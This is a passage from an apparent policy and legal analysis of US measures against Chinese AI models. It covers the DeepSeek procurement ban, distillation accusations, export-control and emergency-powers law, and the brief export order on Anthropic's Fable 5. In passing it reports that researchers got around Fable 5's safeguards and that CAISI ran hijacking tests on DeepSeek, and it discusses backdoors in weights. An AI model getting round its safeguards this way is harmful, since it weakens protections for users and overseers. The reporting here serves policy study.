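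Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued the DeepSeek order on July 24, 2026, the date on the signed copy in the Federal Register, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). However, CyberScoop dates Mullin's letter to June 26, and Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies* gives July 26. If the signed copy is right and the council allowed the full 30 days, it must have notified DeepSeek by June 24, about three weeks before Moonshot launched Kimi K3. The order was probably not a reaction to that launch, then, although Mullin issued it on the day Microsoft published the industry letter.

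The order took effect immediately on July 24, but the Federal Register didn't publish it until October 20, 88 days later. Agencies had until September 22, 60 days after the order took effect, to request an exception. EconoTimes' *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date* (2026) points out that the public learned of the exceptions after that deadline had passed.

The delay probably mattered more to federal contractors than to the agencies, which presumably received the order directly. According to the law firm Wiley's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (Legal 500, 2026), a contractor whose contract includes the relevant clause must make a reasonable inquiry into whether it or a subcontractor has supplied DeepSeek products to the government or used them in the work. It must report any it finds within three business days.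 A company that relied on the Federal Register could have used DeepSeek on a government contract for almost three months before learning it had to stop.

An agency that wants an exception must identify the product, explain why it needs it and describe other ways to reduce the risk. It can ask for a full exemption, a waiver of some requirements or more time. CISA, the cybersecurity agency, decides each request in writing. The public documents don't show whether any agency applied. CAISI is part of a civilian department, so on a plain reading it too would need an exception to keep DeepSeek's weights on its machines. An automatic exemption for testing would have removed that need.

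The secretary must review the order within a year and then annually. DeepSeek can appeal to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of receiving notice of the order. The deadline was September 22 if the 60 days started on July 24, but it is December 19 if publication counted as notice.

The Department of War (formerly the Defense Department) and the director of national intelligence issued their own orders against DeepSeek. Both orders appear in a spreadsheet on a government contracting website and give no reasons, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). Outsiders can therefore examine the reasoning behind only the civilian order.

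The procedure also applies to companies outside China. The first target was Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company. The director of national intelligence barred it from intelligence agencies in September 2025. Homeland Security extended that ban to civilian agencies in October 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026). Officials have to choose a specific supplier and give it a chance to reply, which is an advantage over banning a whole country's products.

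### Reasons that concern the app, and reasons that concern the weights

Homeland Security worries mainly that the Chinese state can access data on DeepSeek's servers. It adds that DeepSeek collects personal information when people open accounts and may track their devices. Prompts from federal employees could also reach China, where officials could combine them with public data to learn about American people and programmes.

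The concerns about account data do not apply when an agency runs the weights on its own server, but the ban also covers instances that DeepSeek does not host. The drafters knew the difference, because the passage on account data in ITPro's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* refers specifically to "DeepSeek-hosted instances of their models".

Two of the reasons reported in MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* could apply to weights run locally. The models may contain malware or other vulnerabilities, and they may produce inaccurate, biased or harmful answers. Every language model sometimes gives inaccurate answers, so the second reason needs a comparison with other models to justify singling out DeepSeek.

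The order's footnotes do little to support the claim about malware and vulnerabilities in the models. Besides the research on the iPhone app, they cite DeepSeek's privacy policy and a House committee report. CAISI's hijacking tests, which were almost ten months old by then, would have been much better evidence, though only against using the tested versions in agents.

The public order reports no confirmed breach, though the council may have had stronger evidence that it couldn't publish. The published evidence is probably enough for government purchasing, which needs less proof, but it would be a poor basis for forbidding a private company to run the weights. A better order would have banned DeepSeek's hosted service outright and allowed the weights on isolated machines after testing.

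The Act defines a supply-chain risk broadly, as the risk that any person may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product. The D.C. Circuit interpreted that definition on September 25, 2026, in a case about Anthropic, an American developer. The Department of War had excluded Anthropic's models because the company refused to let the military use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department used a different section of the Act, which didn't require a recommendation from the council.

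The court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. It held that training a model to refuse certain tasks can count as manipulating it, and that the government doesn't have to show a bad motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. By that reasoning, DeepSeek's training of R1 to avoid subjects that Chinese censors forbid could also be a supply-chain risk, but so could the safeguards of nearly every developer, since they train their models to refuse some tasks too.

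MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not from an American company that openly built restrictions into its product. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the trade association CCIA, calls the ruling troubling and says it leaves contractors less certain of what counts as a risk. These objections matter for open models too, because if the legal standard covers almost every developer, the government's published reasons have to explain why it listed one and not the others.

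### "Developed using DeepSeek implementations"

The order's purchasing clause covers DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products. The removal clause also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Read literally, the order would let an agency buy another company's DeepSeek-based tool but then require the agency to remove it. This mismatch is probably due to careless drafting. *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes the purchasing ban as covering such tools, and Wiley says contractors may not supply them.

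The phrase's ambiguity is a bigger problem. An "implementation" might be a running copy of a DeepSeek model or code the company published. "Developed using" might mean that the finished product depends on the model, or only that somebody used the model while making it. ITPro takes the wider view, describing the ban as covering any technology built with the help of DeepSeek's models.

| Product | Would DeepSeek receive the agency's data? | If the product must run or call a DeepSeek model | If any use of DeepSeek during development counts |
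|---|---|---|---|
| An American chatbot that forwards questions to DeepSeek's hosted service | Yes | Covered | Covered |
| Perplexity's retrained version of R1, on an American server | No | Covered | Covered |
| A model of another design, trained on R1's answers | No | Not covered | Covered |
| Payroll software whose programmers had DeepSeek write some of the code | No | Not covered | Covered |

The wider reading has some basis. CrowdStrike's research suggests that R1 sometimes writes insecure code, and a flaw in payroll software remains even if the software never uses DeepSeek again. But Homeland Security didn't give this as a reason, and the obvious remedy is to check the code. The wider reading would also be very hard to comply with, because a contractor would have to ask every programmer at every subcontractor which AI tools they had used, including for code they wrote before July 2026.

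Gabrielle Hempel, a security strategist at Exabeam, told ITPro that the challenge would be making such requirements clear and technically enforceable. Until officials clarify the phrase, a cautious contractor will probably ban DeepSeek from all its work, because that is easier than arguing about what counts as an implementation. The vague wording therefore extends the ban to people the order may not legally cover.

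Crowell & Moring notes that the civilian order is broader than the military and intelligence ones because it covers products developed using DeepSeek implementations. The same tool could therefore be banned at a tax office but allowed on an army base, where one would expect stricter rules if the tool were dangerous. A clearer rule would cover any product that contains DeepSeek's weights or weights derived from them, or that sends data to a service DeepSeek runs. Someone would still have to find those products, but would know what to look for.

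### Earlier restrictions, and China's response

Many governments had already restricted DeepSeek, usually more narrowly. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked access to it on their computers in February 2025, The Korea Times reports. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Bans Use of DeepSeek on Government Devices* reports that the country's intelligence service had found that DeepSeek recorded users' keyboard patterns, which could identify individuals, and sent the data to Chinese servers. It also lists Australia, Italy and Taiwan among the governments that had already banned DeepSeek from official devices. Cybernews also lists a ban for officials in Belgium and restrictions in Canada, the Czech Republic, India and the Netherlands.

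The US Commerce Department told its staff in March 2025 not to download, view or access any DeepSeek app or website. Several American states also restricted its use. One state's executive order barred employees and contractors from using DeepSeek on state devices and barred anyone from using it over the state's wireless networks, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025).

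A ban on apps and websites fits the evidence about data collection better than the federal order does. It is easy to enforce, because a technician can block an internet address in a few minutes. It does not cover a DeepSeek model built into another company's product, which is presumably why Homeland Security went further. The number of countries that have acted is only weak evidence of danger, since most were responding to the same few facts about DeepSeek's privacy policy and Chinese law.

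China's foreign ministry responded on the day the order appeared in the Federal Register. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, said China opposed stretching the concept of national security and politicising trade and technology, and would protect the rights of Chinese companies. She didn't address the complaints about servers and device tracking. China could have responded more effectively by pointing out that an agency can run the weights without sending DeepSeek any data.

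### Choosing by country or by owner

If Chinese law is the reason for distrusting DeepSeek, banning only DeepSeek makes little sense. CyberScoop notes that DeepSeek is the only Chinese AI model named in the order. An agency that removed R1 in July could have replaced it with Alibaba's Qwen or Moonshot's Kimi, whose developers are subject to the same law. A country-of-origin rule would cover all three.

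Senator Josh Hawley introduced the broadest early version in January 2025. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would forbid importing AI technology developed in China and exporting American AI technology there. If downloading a file counts as importing it, a student who installed R1 on a laptop would break the law. The CHINA FIREWALL Act, another bill in Congress, also applies by country of origin. In early 2025, Georgia and Kansas legislators proposed much narrower bans that would keep DeepSeek and other Chinese models off state government devices.

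A model's country of origin can be hard to determine, especially if the model is a modified version of another. Cursor's Composer 2 comes from an American company but started as a version of Kimi, a Chinese model. A Chinese developer might also train a model in a rented data centre in Malaysia, or move its headquarters to Singapore and keep its engineers in Beijing. A drafter has to decide whether a model counts as Chinese based on where its developer is registered, who owns the developer, where the model was trained or which model it was built from, and each test gives a different list of banned models.

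The rule is also unfair to a Chinese developer whose model performs well, as Kimi K2.5 did in Booz Allen's tests. A country rule makes more sense for hosted services, because the state's power over a company's servers doesn't depend on how well the company's model performs.

Ownership is a narrower test. One Senate bill would remove from executive agencies the DeepSeek application and any successor from High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind DeepSeek, or an entity it owns, according to CongressDocket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. This wording would cover a renamed app, which a ban on the name "DeepSeek" might miss, but not an app from a new company that DeepSeek's founder set up with separate money. The bill is also written for applications and services, so it is doubtful whether it covers model weights that somebody else runs.

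Military ties are another possible test. The defence secretary must publish a list of "Chinese military companies" every year until the end of 2030, according to a Federal Register (2026) notice from June. That month's update added the AI developers Alibaba and Baidu. Holland & Knight (2026) also lists the electric-car maker BYD and the solar-panel maker JA Solar among the additions. The list includes car and solar-panel companies, so it was clearly not designed to identify dangerous AI models. It could still help a defence buyer avoid depending on a supplier with ties to China's armed forces, but those ties don't show what the weights of Alibaba's Qwen models will do on an American server.

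### Distillation as a ground for listing

A government could instead choose which developers to ban by what they have done. The main accusation in 2026 was distillation. On September 8, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI issued an advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of "malicious distillation" of American models. They said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". That is a much weaker claim than saying the government ordered it. The DeepSeek order came more than six weeks before the advisory and doesn't rely on it.

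The figures suggest roughly a thousand tokens per exchange, about the length of a detailed answer. A total of 5 billion tokens would be about 0.01% of the 40 trillion that a large model might be trained on. The copied answers could still matter a great deal, because developers can use them late in training to teach skills such as coding. But the total doesn't show how much any one company took or which of its models benefited.

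The accusation that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable to make Kimi K3 is more specific, so it is easier to check. Moonshot denies it. Nathan Lambert objects that Fable 5 probably came out too late to have contributed, and the dates support him. The administration had acted against Fable 5 by about June 12, and Kimi K3 launched on July 16, so Moonshot would have had little time to collect Fable 5's answers, train on them and test the result.

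Lambert's objection doesn't rule out that Moonshot used Fable's answers in a final stage of training, or answers from an earlier Anthropic model over a much longer period. Anthropic's records could show which accounts sent the requests, how many they sent and whether the questions looked like an attempt to build training data. Only Moonshot's training records, or a former employee, could show directly that the answers went into Kimi K3. Neither side had published that kind of evidence when Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot in July, so his accusation was not yet a good basis for naming the company on a list.

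The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill in Congress, targets this kind of copying. Any such law has to distinguish it from ordinary distillation, which Kratsios himself praised. American companies also train on other models' answers. CTGT, for example, trained a model on DeepSeek's. A workable definition would therefore require some further conduct, such as creating accounts under false names or evading a block after the provider had refused service. It should also apply to an American company that did the same things to a competitor.

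The law that Homeland Security used against DeepSeek is poorly suited to banning a model for distillation. That law protects the products an agency uses, and training Moonshot's Kimi on Claude's answers doesn't make Kimi more dangerous to install. A lawyer might argue that the law applies because distillation "extracts data" from Claude, which some agencies have used, but removing Kimi from an agency's computers wouldn't stop Moonshot from sending Claude more questions. A ban for distillation would be a punishment, and its main value would be to deter other developers.

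A ban would be a weak punishment for a company that gives its weights away. Moonshot would lose customers for its hosted service and licence fees from large American sellers, but it could go on releasing models to everyone else. The ban would also hurt American startups, although they hadn't copied anything. A fine on the developer would be fairer, if the United States had a way to collect it.

### Trade remedies instead of a security ban

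Another proposal is to treat improper distillation as unfair trade. Under Section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930, a company can complain to the International Trade Commission that imports benefit from unfair competition, including stolen trade secrets, and the commission can block those imports. This would be a better way to settle the facts about Kimi K3 than an accusation from the White House, because Anthropic would have to present its evidence to the commission and Moonshot could challenge it.

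The International Trade Commission's main remedy is designed for goods that arrive at a port. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled in *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* that the commission's power covers physical articles and not digital files sent over the internet. The files in that case were models of patients' teeth, but the reasoning would apply equally to Kimi K3's weights. Congress would have to change the law before the commission could do much about an open release.

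A tariff wouldn't help either. Moonshot doesn't charge for the download, so even a 100% duty would be zero. Anthropic might also struggle to show that the copied answers were trade secrets, because it sells answers to anyone with an account. Trade cases often take more than a year, and open models are only about four months behind closed ones, so Moonshot would probably have replaced Kimi K3 before the commission ruled.

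Trade law could still be useful against the paid part of a developer's business, such as a hosted service or a licence, if Congress extended it to digital products. Using it would also keep the dispute about theft separate from the question of whether a model is safe to run. Officials would have less reason to describe a commercial complaint as a security threat, and their security warnings would be more credible. But a trade remedy would be no more effective than a developer ban against weights already in circulation.

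### Getting off the list

The DeepSeek order doesn't specify what the company must change to get off the list. DeepSeek could repair its iPhone app and still have no way of knowing whether the repair counted toward its removal. The annual review might help, but a secretary could presumably complete it by deciding that nothing important had changed. Inside Government Contracts describes a supplier's options after an order as limited.

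The list of Chinese military companies is somewhat better in this respect. The defence secretary must consider additions and deletions at least once a year. A listed company can ask for reconsideration when its circumstances or affiliations have materially changed, according to DLA Piper (2026). This works because the list has a stated test, so a company that has sold a subsidiary or ended a military partnership can cite the change as evidence that it no longer meets the test.

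A developer ban should have a similar test for each reason behind it. The conditions below are suggestions, and some reasons leave the developer with very little it can do.

| Reason for listing | What should get the developer off | How someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in an app | A repaired version | An independent team repeats the original test |
| User data within reach of a foreign government | Moving the data and control over it to a company that the government can't compel | Auditors examine the servers, contracts and staff access |
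| A flaw in the weights | A new version without the flaw, with the old version still restricted | Testers use the original trigger or attack and try new ones |
| Military ties or ownership | A sale or a real end to the relationship | Company records, although hidden control is hard to rule out |
| Improper distillation | Stopping, compensating the victim and opening the training records of later models | Logs from closed developers and an outside audit |
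| The law of the developer's country | Relocation or a change in the law; for local weights, an exemption | Lawyers can check the law, and testers can check the weights |

Moving the servers outside China wouldn't satisfy the condition about data if the Chinese parent company could still log in to them. Using an independent American host would satisfy it. Agencies would then have to trust DeepSeek only for the weights, which they could test separately.

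For open models, the government should also delist versions individually, because a new release doesn't repair the copies already in use. If DeepSeek fixed the hijacking problem in its next release, the government could allow that release and keep the restriction on R1-0528. Removing the whole company from the list would wrongly suggest that the old files were safe.

Diplomacy may decide whether a developer is banned, regardless of test results. An interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek to the export blacklist in 2025, but the administration delayed the listing to avoid tension with Beijing, according to a Reuters report published by Aaj TV, *US delays blacklisting DeepSeek, over 100 Chinese firms* (2026). A government that delays a listing for diplomatic reasons could also remove one as part of a trade deal, even if the company had fixed nothing. Agencies would then have to judge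 for themselves whether DeepSeek had become safe to buy.

One safeguard would be to let every order lapse after a year unless the secretary renewed it with published reasons. Officials would have to repeat the tests on the developer's current models, and the developer would know which complaints remained. This would take little work if the government had listed only a few companies, but it would become a serious burden if officials listed all six developers in the September advisory, whose models change every few months. Still, if officials had no time to review a ban, it would probably be out of date anyway.

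## Finding the legal power and surviving a court challenge

The DeepSeek order binds only federal agencies and their contractors, because the procurement law behind it gives officials no power over anyone else. The government needs a different law to stop Airbnb or a student from using a model. Unless Congress writes one, officials have to rely on laws about exports, dealings with foreign enemies and equipment from foreign suppliers. These laws are all hard to apply to a free file that an American has already downloaded.

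### Export rules and published software

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which require a licence to send certain goods, software or technical information abroad. The regulations cover exports, shipments from one foreign country to another, and changes of user within a foreign country. An American who downloads Kimi K3 from a Chinese server is importing it, so the regulations do not require a licence.

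The same American might later export the weights, for instance by sending them to an office in Singapore. Even giving them to a foreign engineer in California could count, because the regulations treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country. But the regulations exempt published material, which eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* describes as unclassified software and technology that is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* gives free apps posted online as an example.

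A government lawyer might argue that Kimi K3's licence restricts dissemination because it places a condition on large sellers. The argument looks weak, since the condition limits who may sell access but doesn't stop anyone from passing on the files. The same argument could not be made about Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which has the permissive MIT licence.

BIS has controlled model weights directly only once, in the Biden administration's rule of January 2025. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the rule covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, but exempted any trained with less compute than the largest open-weight model. The release of a large enough open-weight model would therefore have lifted the controls on some closed models.

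The rule did extend to foreign models, since weights trained anywhere in the world on American chips could fall under it, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. American export law has come no closer to covering a model like Kimi K3, and even this rule would not have applied once the weights were published. The Trump administration's rescission was at first only a promise not to enforce the rule, and the text stayed in the regulations until November 19, 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

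BIS could narrow the export-control exemption for published material, as it did for guns in 2020. Files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a firearm remain controlled even after someone posts them online. A similar exception for dangerous weights would let the government stop Meta from publishing a model, but it wouldn't affect one that Moonshot had published in China. It would also invite a challenge on free-speech grounds.

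### What the Entity List does to a free download

The Entity List is part of the same regulations and has the same limits. A typical entry requires a licence to send the listed company any "items subject to the EAR", and officials refuse these licences by default, as a notice on govinfo, the government's document site, shows. When someone downloads Zhipu's GLM-5.2, the file travels from the listed company to the user, so the licence requirement doesn't cover it. Listing a company also doesn't forbid Americans to pay it. This is why Zhipu's models stayed available after its listing.

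A listing does affect what users can send to the listed company. If an engineer pastes controlled drawings of chip-making equipment into Zhipu's hosted chatbot, they have probably exported the drawings to a listed company. National Law Review warns that a business with controlled technology can break export law through the way it uses a Chinese model. If the business runs the same weights on its own server, it sends Zhipu nothing. The listing therefore gives a cautious American business a reason to move from Zhipu's paid service to its free weights, which is the opposite of what someone worried about open weights would want.

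### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is much stronger. Once the president has declared an emergency over a foreign threat, the government can block transactions involving property in which a foreigner has an interest. Officials floated an emergency declaration covering Chinese models, among other options, in July 2026, according to Just Security. If the Treasury put Moonshot on its sanctions list, Americans could no longer pay it or provide it with services. Large sellers would have to end their licence agreements with it, and Hugging Face would probably have to close its account.

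Someone who already has the weights doesn't pay Moonshot or contact it, so the Treasury would have to show that the company still has a property interest in the copy. *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a case about the cryptocurrency-anonymizing service Tornado Cash, suggests how a court might approach that question. A federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not sanction programs that nobody could alter or switch off, because nobody could own them. The government would have a stronger argument that Moonshot has an interest in its weights, because the company sets licence terms and collects fees under them. That argument would be much weaker for GLM-5.2, whose licence requires almost nothing of users.

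Congress also exempted "information or informational materials" from the Act through the Berman Amendment. The exemption covers books, films and recordings in any format. In 2020 the first Trump administration tried to use the Act to ban TikTok, and two federal courts blocked the ban, partly because of this exemption. John Costello, who oversaw the creation of the Commerce Department's office for reviewing foreign technology, called the amendment "a proxy for the First Amendment" in comments republished by the think tank CNAS.

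Nobody knows yet whether model weights count as informational materials. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it arguable that Anthropic's Fable and its answers qualify. Weights are information in the plain sense, and the statute's examples include CD-ROMs. But most people download a model to get work done, as they would buy a machine. A court might well protect the person who publishes or studies the weights but let the government restrict a company that sells a service based on them.

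### The supply-chain power and the Kaspersky ban

Executive Order 13873, which President Trump signed in May 2019, is the legal power best suited to restricting imported models. The order (Federal Register, 2019) lets the commerce secretary prohibit the "acquisition, importation, transfer, installation, dealing in, or use" of information technology. The secretary must find that the technology comes from someone under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction. The secretary must also find an undue risk of sabotage, an undue risk of catastrophe for critical infrastructure or the digital economy, or some other unacceptable risk to national security.

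Moonshot is in Beijing, so the finding about jurisdiction would be easy to make. Weights probably count as information technology, since the definition includes any software mainly intended for processing data. The secretary can also act on a whole class of transactions, or allow some on conditions. Commerce's draft rules of summer 2025, which The Decoder describes as protecting domestic supply chains from Chinese open models, would probably have relied on this order.

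The Commerce Department first used the power to ban one company's products nationwide in June 2024, against Kaspersky. The company had to stop new sales to Americans on July 20 and stop sending updates on September 29. Other companies also had to stop reselling its software or building it into their own products on September 29. The ban did not cover Kaspersky's training courses and threat reports, which consisted mainly of information. The department told existing customers they could keep using the software without penalty, at their own risk.

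The department did not need to restrict users, because cutting off updates was enough to make most customers switch. A downloaded model keeps working indefinitely, so the same order against Moonshot would end its hosted service and licence deals but leave every existing copy as useful as before. To do more, the secretary would have to forbid American hosts from offering the weights, and perhaps businesses from running them.

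The executive order's wording is broad enough for that, since it includes "use". But it applies only to property in which a foreigner has some interest, which raises the same problem as in Tornado Cash. Its authority also comes from the emergency powers act, so a challenger would raise the Berman Amendment again.

In January 2025 the department used the same power for a category of products, banning certain software with ties to China or Russia from internet-connected cars. That rule exempts open-source software if its full source code is available in a form people can read. Copying this exemption into an AI rule probably wouldn't protect open models, because people can't read weights the way they read source code, and few developers publish their training code.

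### Whether weights are speech

Even a clear statutory power has to satisfy the Constitution. The First Amendment cases closest to open weights began in the 1990s with Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who needed a government licence to publish the source code of an encryption program. A district court and then a Ninth Circuit panel sided with him. They reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, so the licensing scheme was a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak.

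The case never became binding precedent. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before the court could decide it. Another appeals court agreed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to build a model but not the weights. It relies on the distinction in Bernstein's case between source code, which people can read, and object code, which only instructs a machine. Weights seem closer to object code, because nobody can learn an idea by reading Kimi K3's weights and no person chose them one by one. The comparison isn't perfect, though, since researchers do learn from weights by examining them with other software.

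A court may not need to settle the point. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the order targeted what the program did. Under that approach, a restriction must serve an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas and must not burden much more speech than that purpose requires. A ban on publishing models found capable of taking over company networks would have a good chance of surviving a challenge, but a ban on all open releases would probably fail because nearly all the models it covered would be harmless.

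A licensing system could also be challenged on its procedure. Mark and Scher think courts would probably allow the government to require approval before a model's release. But in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that officials who require advance permission must decide quickly and that a court must be able to review a refusal promptly. A system that let an agency delay its decision indefinitely would be easy to challenge.

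Moonshot couldn't bring a First Amendment case over a ban on Kimi K3, because the Supreme Court has held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, but Americans who want the model could. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the court struck down a law that made people ask the post office before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Hugging Face or a university laboratory could make a similar argument about model weights. The argument would be strongest if officials had justified the ban by citing the model's pro-Beijing answers, because courts are much more suspicious of laws aimed at opinions than of laws aimed at security flaws.

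### What the TikTok ruling allows

The government's best precedent is *TikTok v. Garland*. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or lose access to American app stores and hosting companies. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025. The Court assumed that the law affected speech but accepted that Congress had a good reason unrelated to anyone's opinions, which was to stop China from collecting data on 170 million American users.

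The TikTok law penalizes app stores and hosts, not users, so it is an obvious template for a law on Chinese models. That approach might well work for DeepSeek's hosted service, which collects data much as TikTok does. But weights that run on an American server send no data to China, and the court stressed that its decision was narrow. The government would need another reason to restrict the weights, such as a backdoor, and the evidence of backdoors is thin.

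ByteDance could also keep TikTok on the market by selling it. If Moonshot sold its whole business to an American company, the published weights of Kimi K3 would not change, so a court might reasonably question whether the sale had fixed anything.

### Fair procedure

A company that loses property to a national-security order has some right to know why. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the government ordered a Chinese-owned American company to give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit ruled that officials should have shown the company the unclassified evidence and let it reply before they issued the order. A developer with no property or presence in the United States may not have that right. An American company that built its product on Kimi K3 would have a better claim than Moonshot, the model's developer.

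Courts can also examine whether the evidence supports a listing. In 2021 a federal judge blocked the Defense Department from treating the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company. The department had relied partly on an award given to Xiaomi's founder and on the company's investments in 5G and AI. The department soon agreed to remove Xiaomi from the list. An order against Moonshot could fail in the same way if it rested on the distillation accusation alone, without Anthropic's logs or Moonshot's training records.

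Export decisions are harder to challenge in court, because Congress exempted most of them from ordinary court review of agency decisions. Cremean (2025) argues that courts will uphold them. A challenger can still claim that officials exceeded their powers under the statute or violated the Constitution. Mark and Scher expect the claim about exceeding statutory powers to be a serious obstacle to any ambitious AI rule, since the Supreme Court has become reluctant to find sweeping new powers in old statutes. They conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law.

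### Naming a company in a statute

The Constitution bars Congress from passing a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without a trial. Kaspersky argued that a 2017 statute barring federal agencies from using its products was a bill of attainder, and lost in the D.C. Circuit in 2018. The court found that Congress was protecting government computers and that the harm to Kaspersky's business was not punishment. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, lost a similar case in a Texas district court in 2020 over a law that stopped agencies from buying its equipment or dealing with contractors that used it.

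Both laws concerned how the government spends its own money, so they are weaker support for a ban on private use. In December 2024, the D.C. Circuit rejected the same argument from TikTok in a case about private use, but ByteDance could avoid that ban by selling TikTok.

The reason Congress gives would matter a lot. A statute that named Moonshot because testers had found a backdoor in Kimi K3 would look like protection, while one that named the company because it had copied Anthropic's model would look much more like a penalty for past conduct, which is a job for a court. The rule applies only to legislatures, so it wouldn't protect Moonshot from a listing by the Commerce Department.

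### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The United States has tried restricting models by name, although those models were American and closed. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of security partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of those safeguards, and the government learned of it.

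At 5:21 pm on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

BIS used an "is informed" letter, which can impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately and without public consultation, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The letter cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, accepts that there was some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but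 finds no precedent for applying the military-intelligence rule to all foreigners, including Canadians.

Using a hosted model also probably doesn't count as an export. The customer sends a question and gets an answer, and the weights stay on the company's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Harvard Law Review compares hosted access to sharing object code. A company can give a foreign employee in the United States a program's object code without exporting it, even though a skilled engineer could work backwards to the source code. By the same logic, ordinary access to a model shouldn't count as an export just because a customer might distil it.

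Rozenshtein thinks export control law applies most clearly to model weights. The law is strongest when a company keeps its weights secret, may not cover paid access to a model, and is useless once the weights are public.

BIS has since gone further with its November rule on overseas data centres. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier lobbied for a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it assumed it needed new legislation.

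The June order ended before any court decided whether it was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 and asked a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). The complaint claims that the order exceeded both the export-control statute and the emergency powers act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). On June 26 the Commerce Department let approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 became available again the next day, after 18 days of controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked closely with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, 2026).

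The two sides never agreed on how serious the problem was. David Sacks said the flaw made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic says the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and to show how an attacker could exploit one of them. It says weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could do the same tasks when it tested them. If that is right, the order kept from the public an ability that a Chinese model already offered, and the comparison needed to estimate marginal risk would have shown this in a few days.

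Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. The government's order therefore had some effect, but only because one company controlled all access to the model.

None of this would have worked with an open model. Officials could treat Fable 5 and Mythos 5 separately, even though they share an underlying model, because Anthropic controlled the safeguards that distinguished them. Users of an open model can remove its filters, so an order would have to cover the weights, and a new filter from the developer wouldn't be a reason to lift the order. Officials would also have had to send a letter to every American host, and each host could have replied that the export rules don't cover published software.

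The order is also a warning about process. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specifics about the security concern. The public saw the text only because Bloomberg published it four days later. A large company in daily contact with officials could negotiate its way out of the order in under three weeks, but a small developer of open models, or a university that had fine-tuned one, would have had much more trouble finding out what it had to fix.

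### Withdrawing a model in the European Union

The European Commission has a more direct power under Article 93 of the AI Act, which lets it require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider has a right to be heard and can go to the EU's courts. National authorities can separately order companies to withdraw an AI system that presents a risk, such as a chatbot built on the model.

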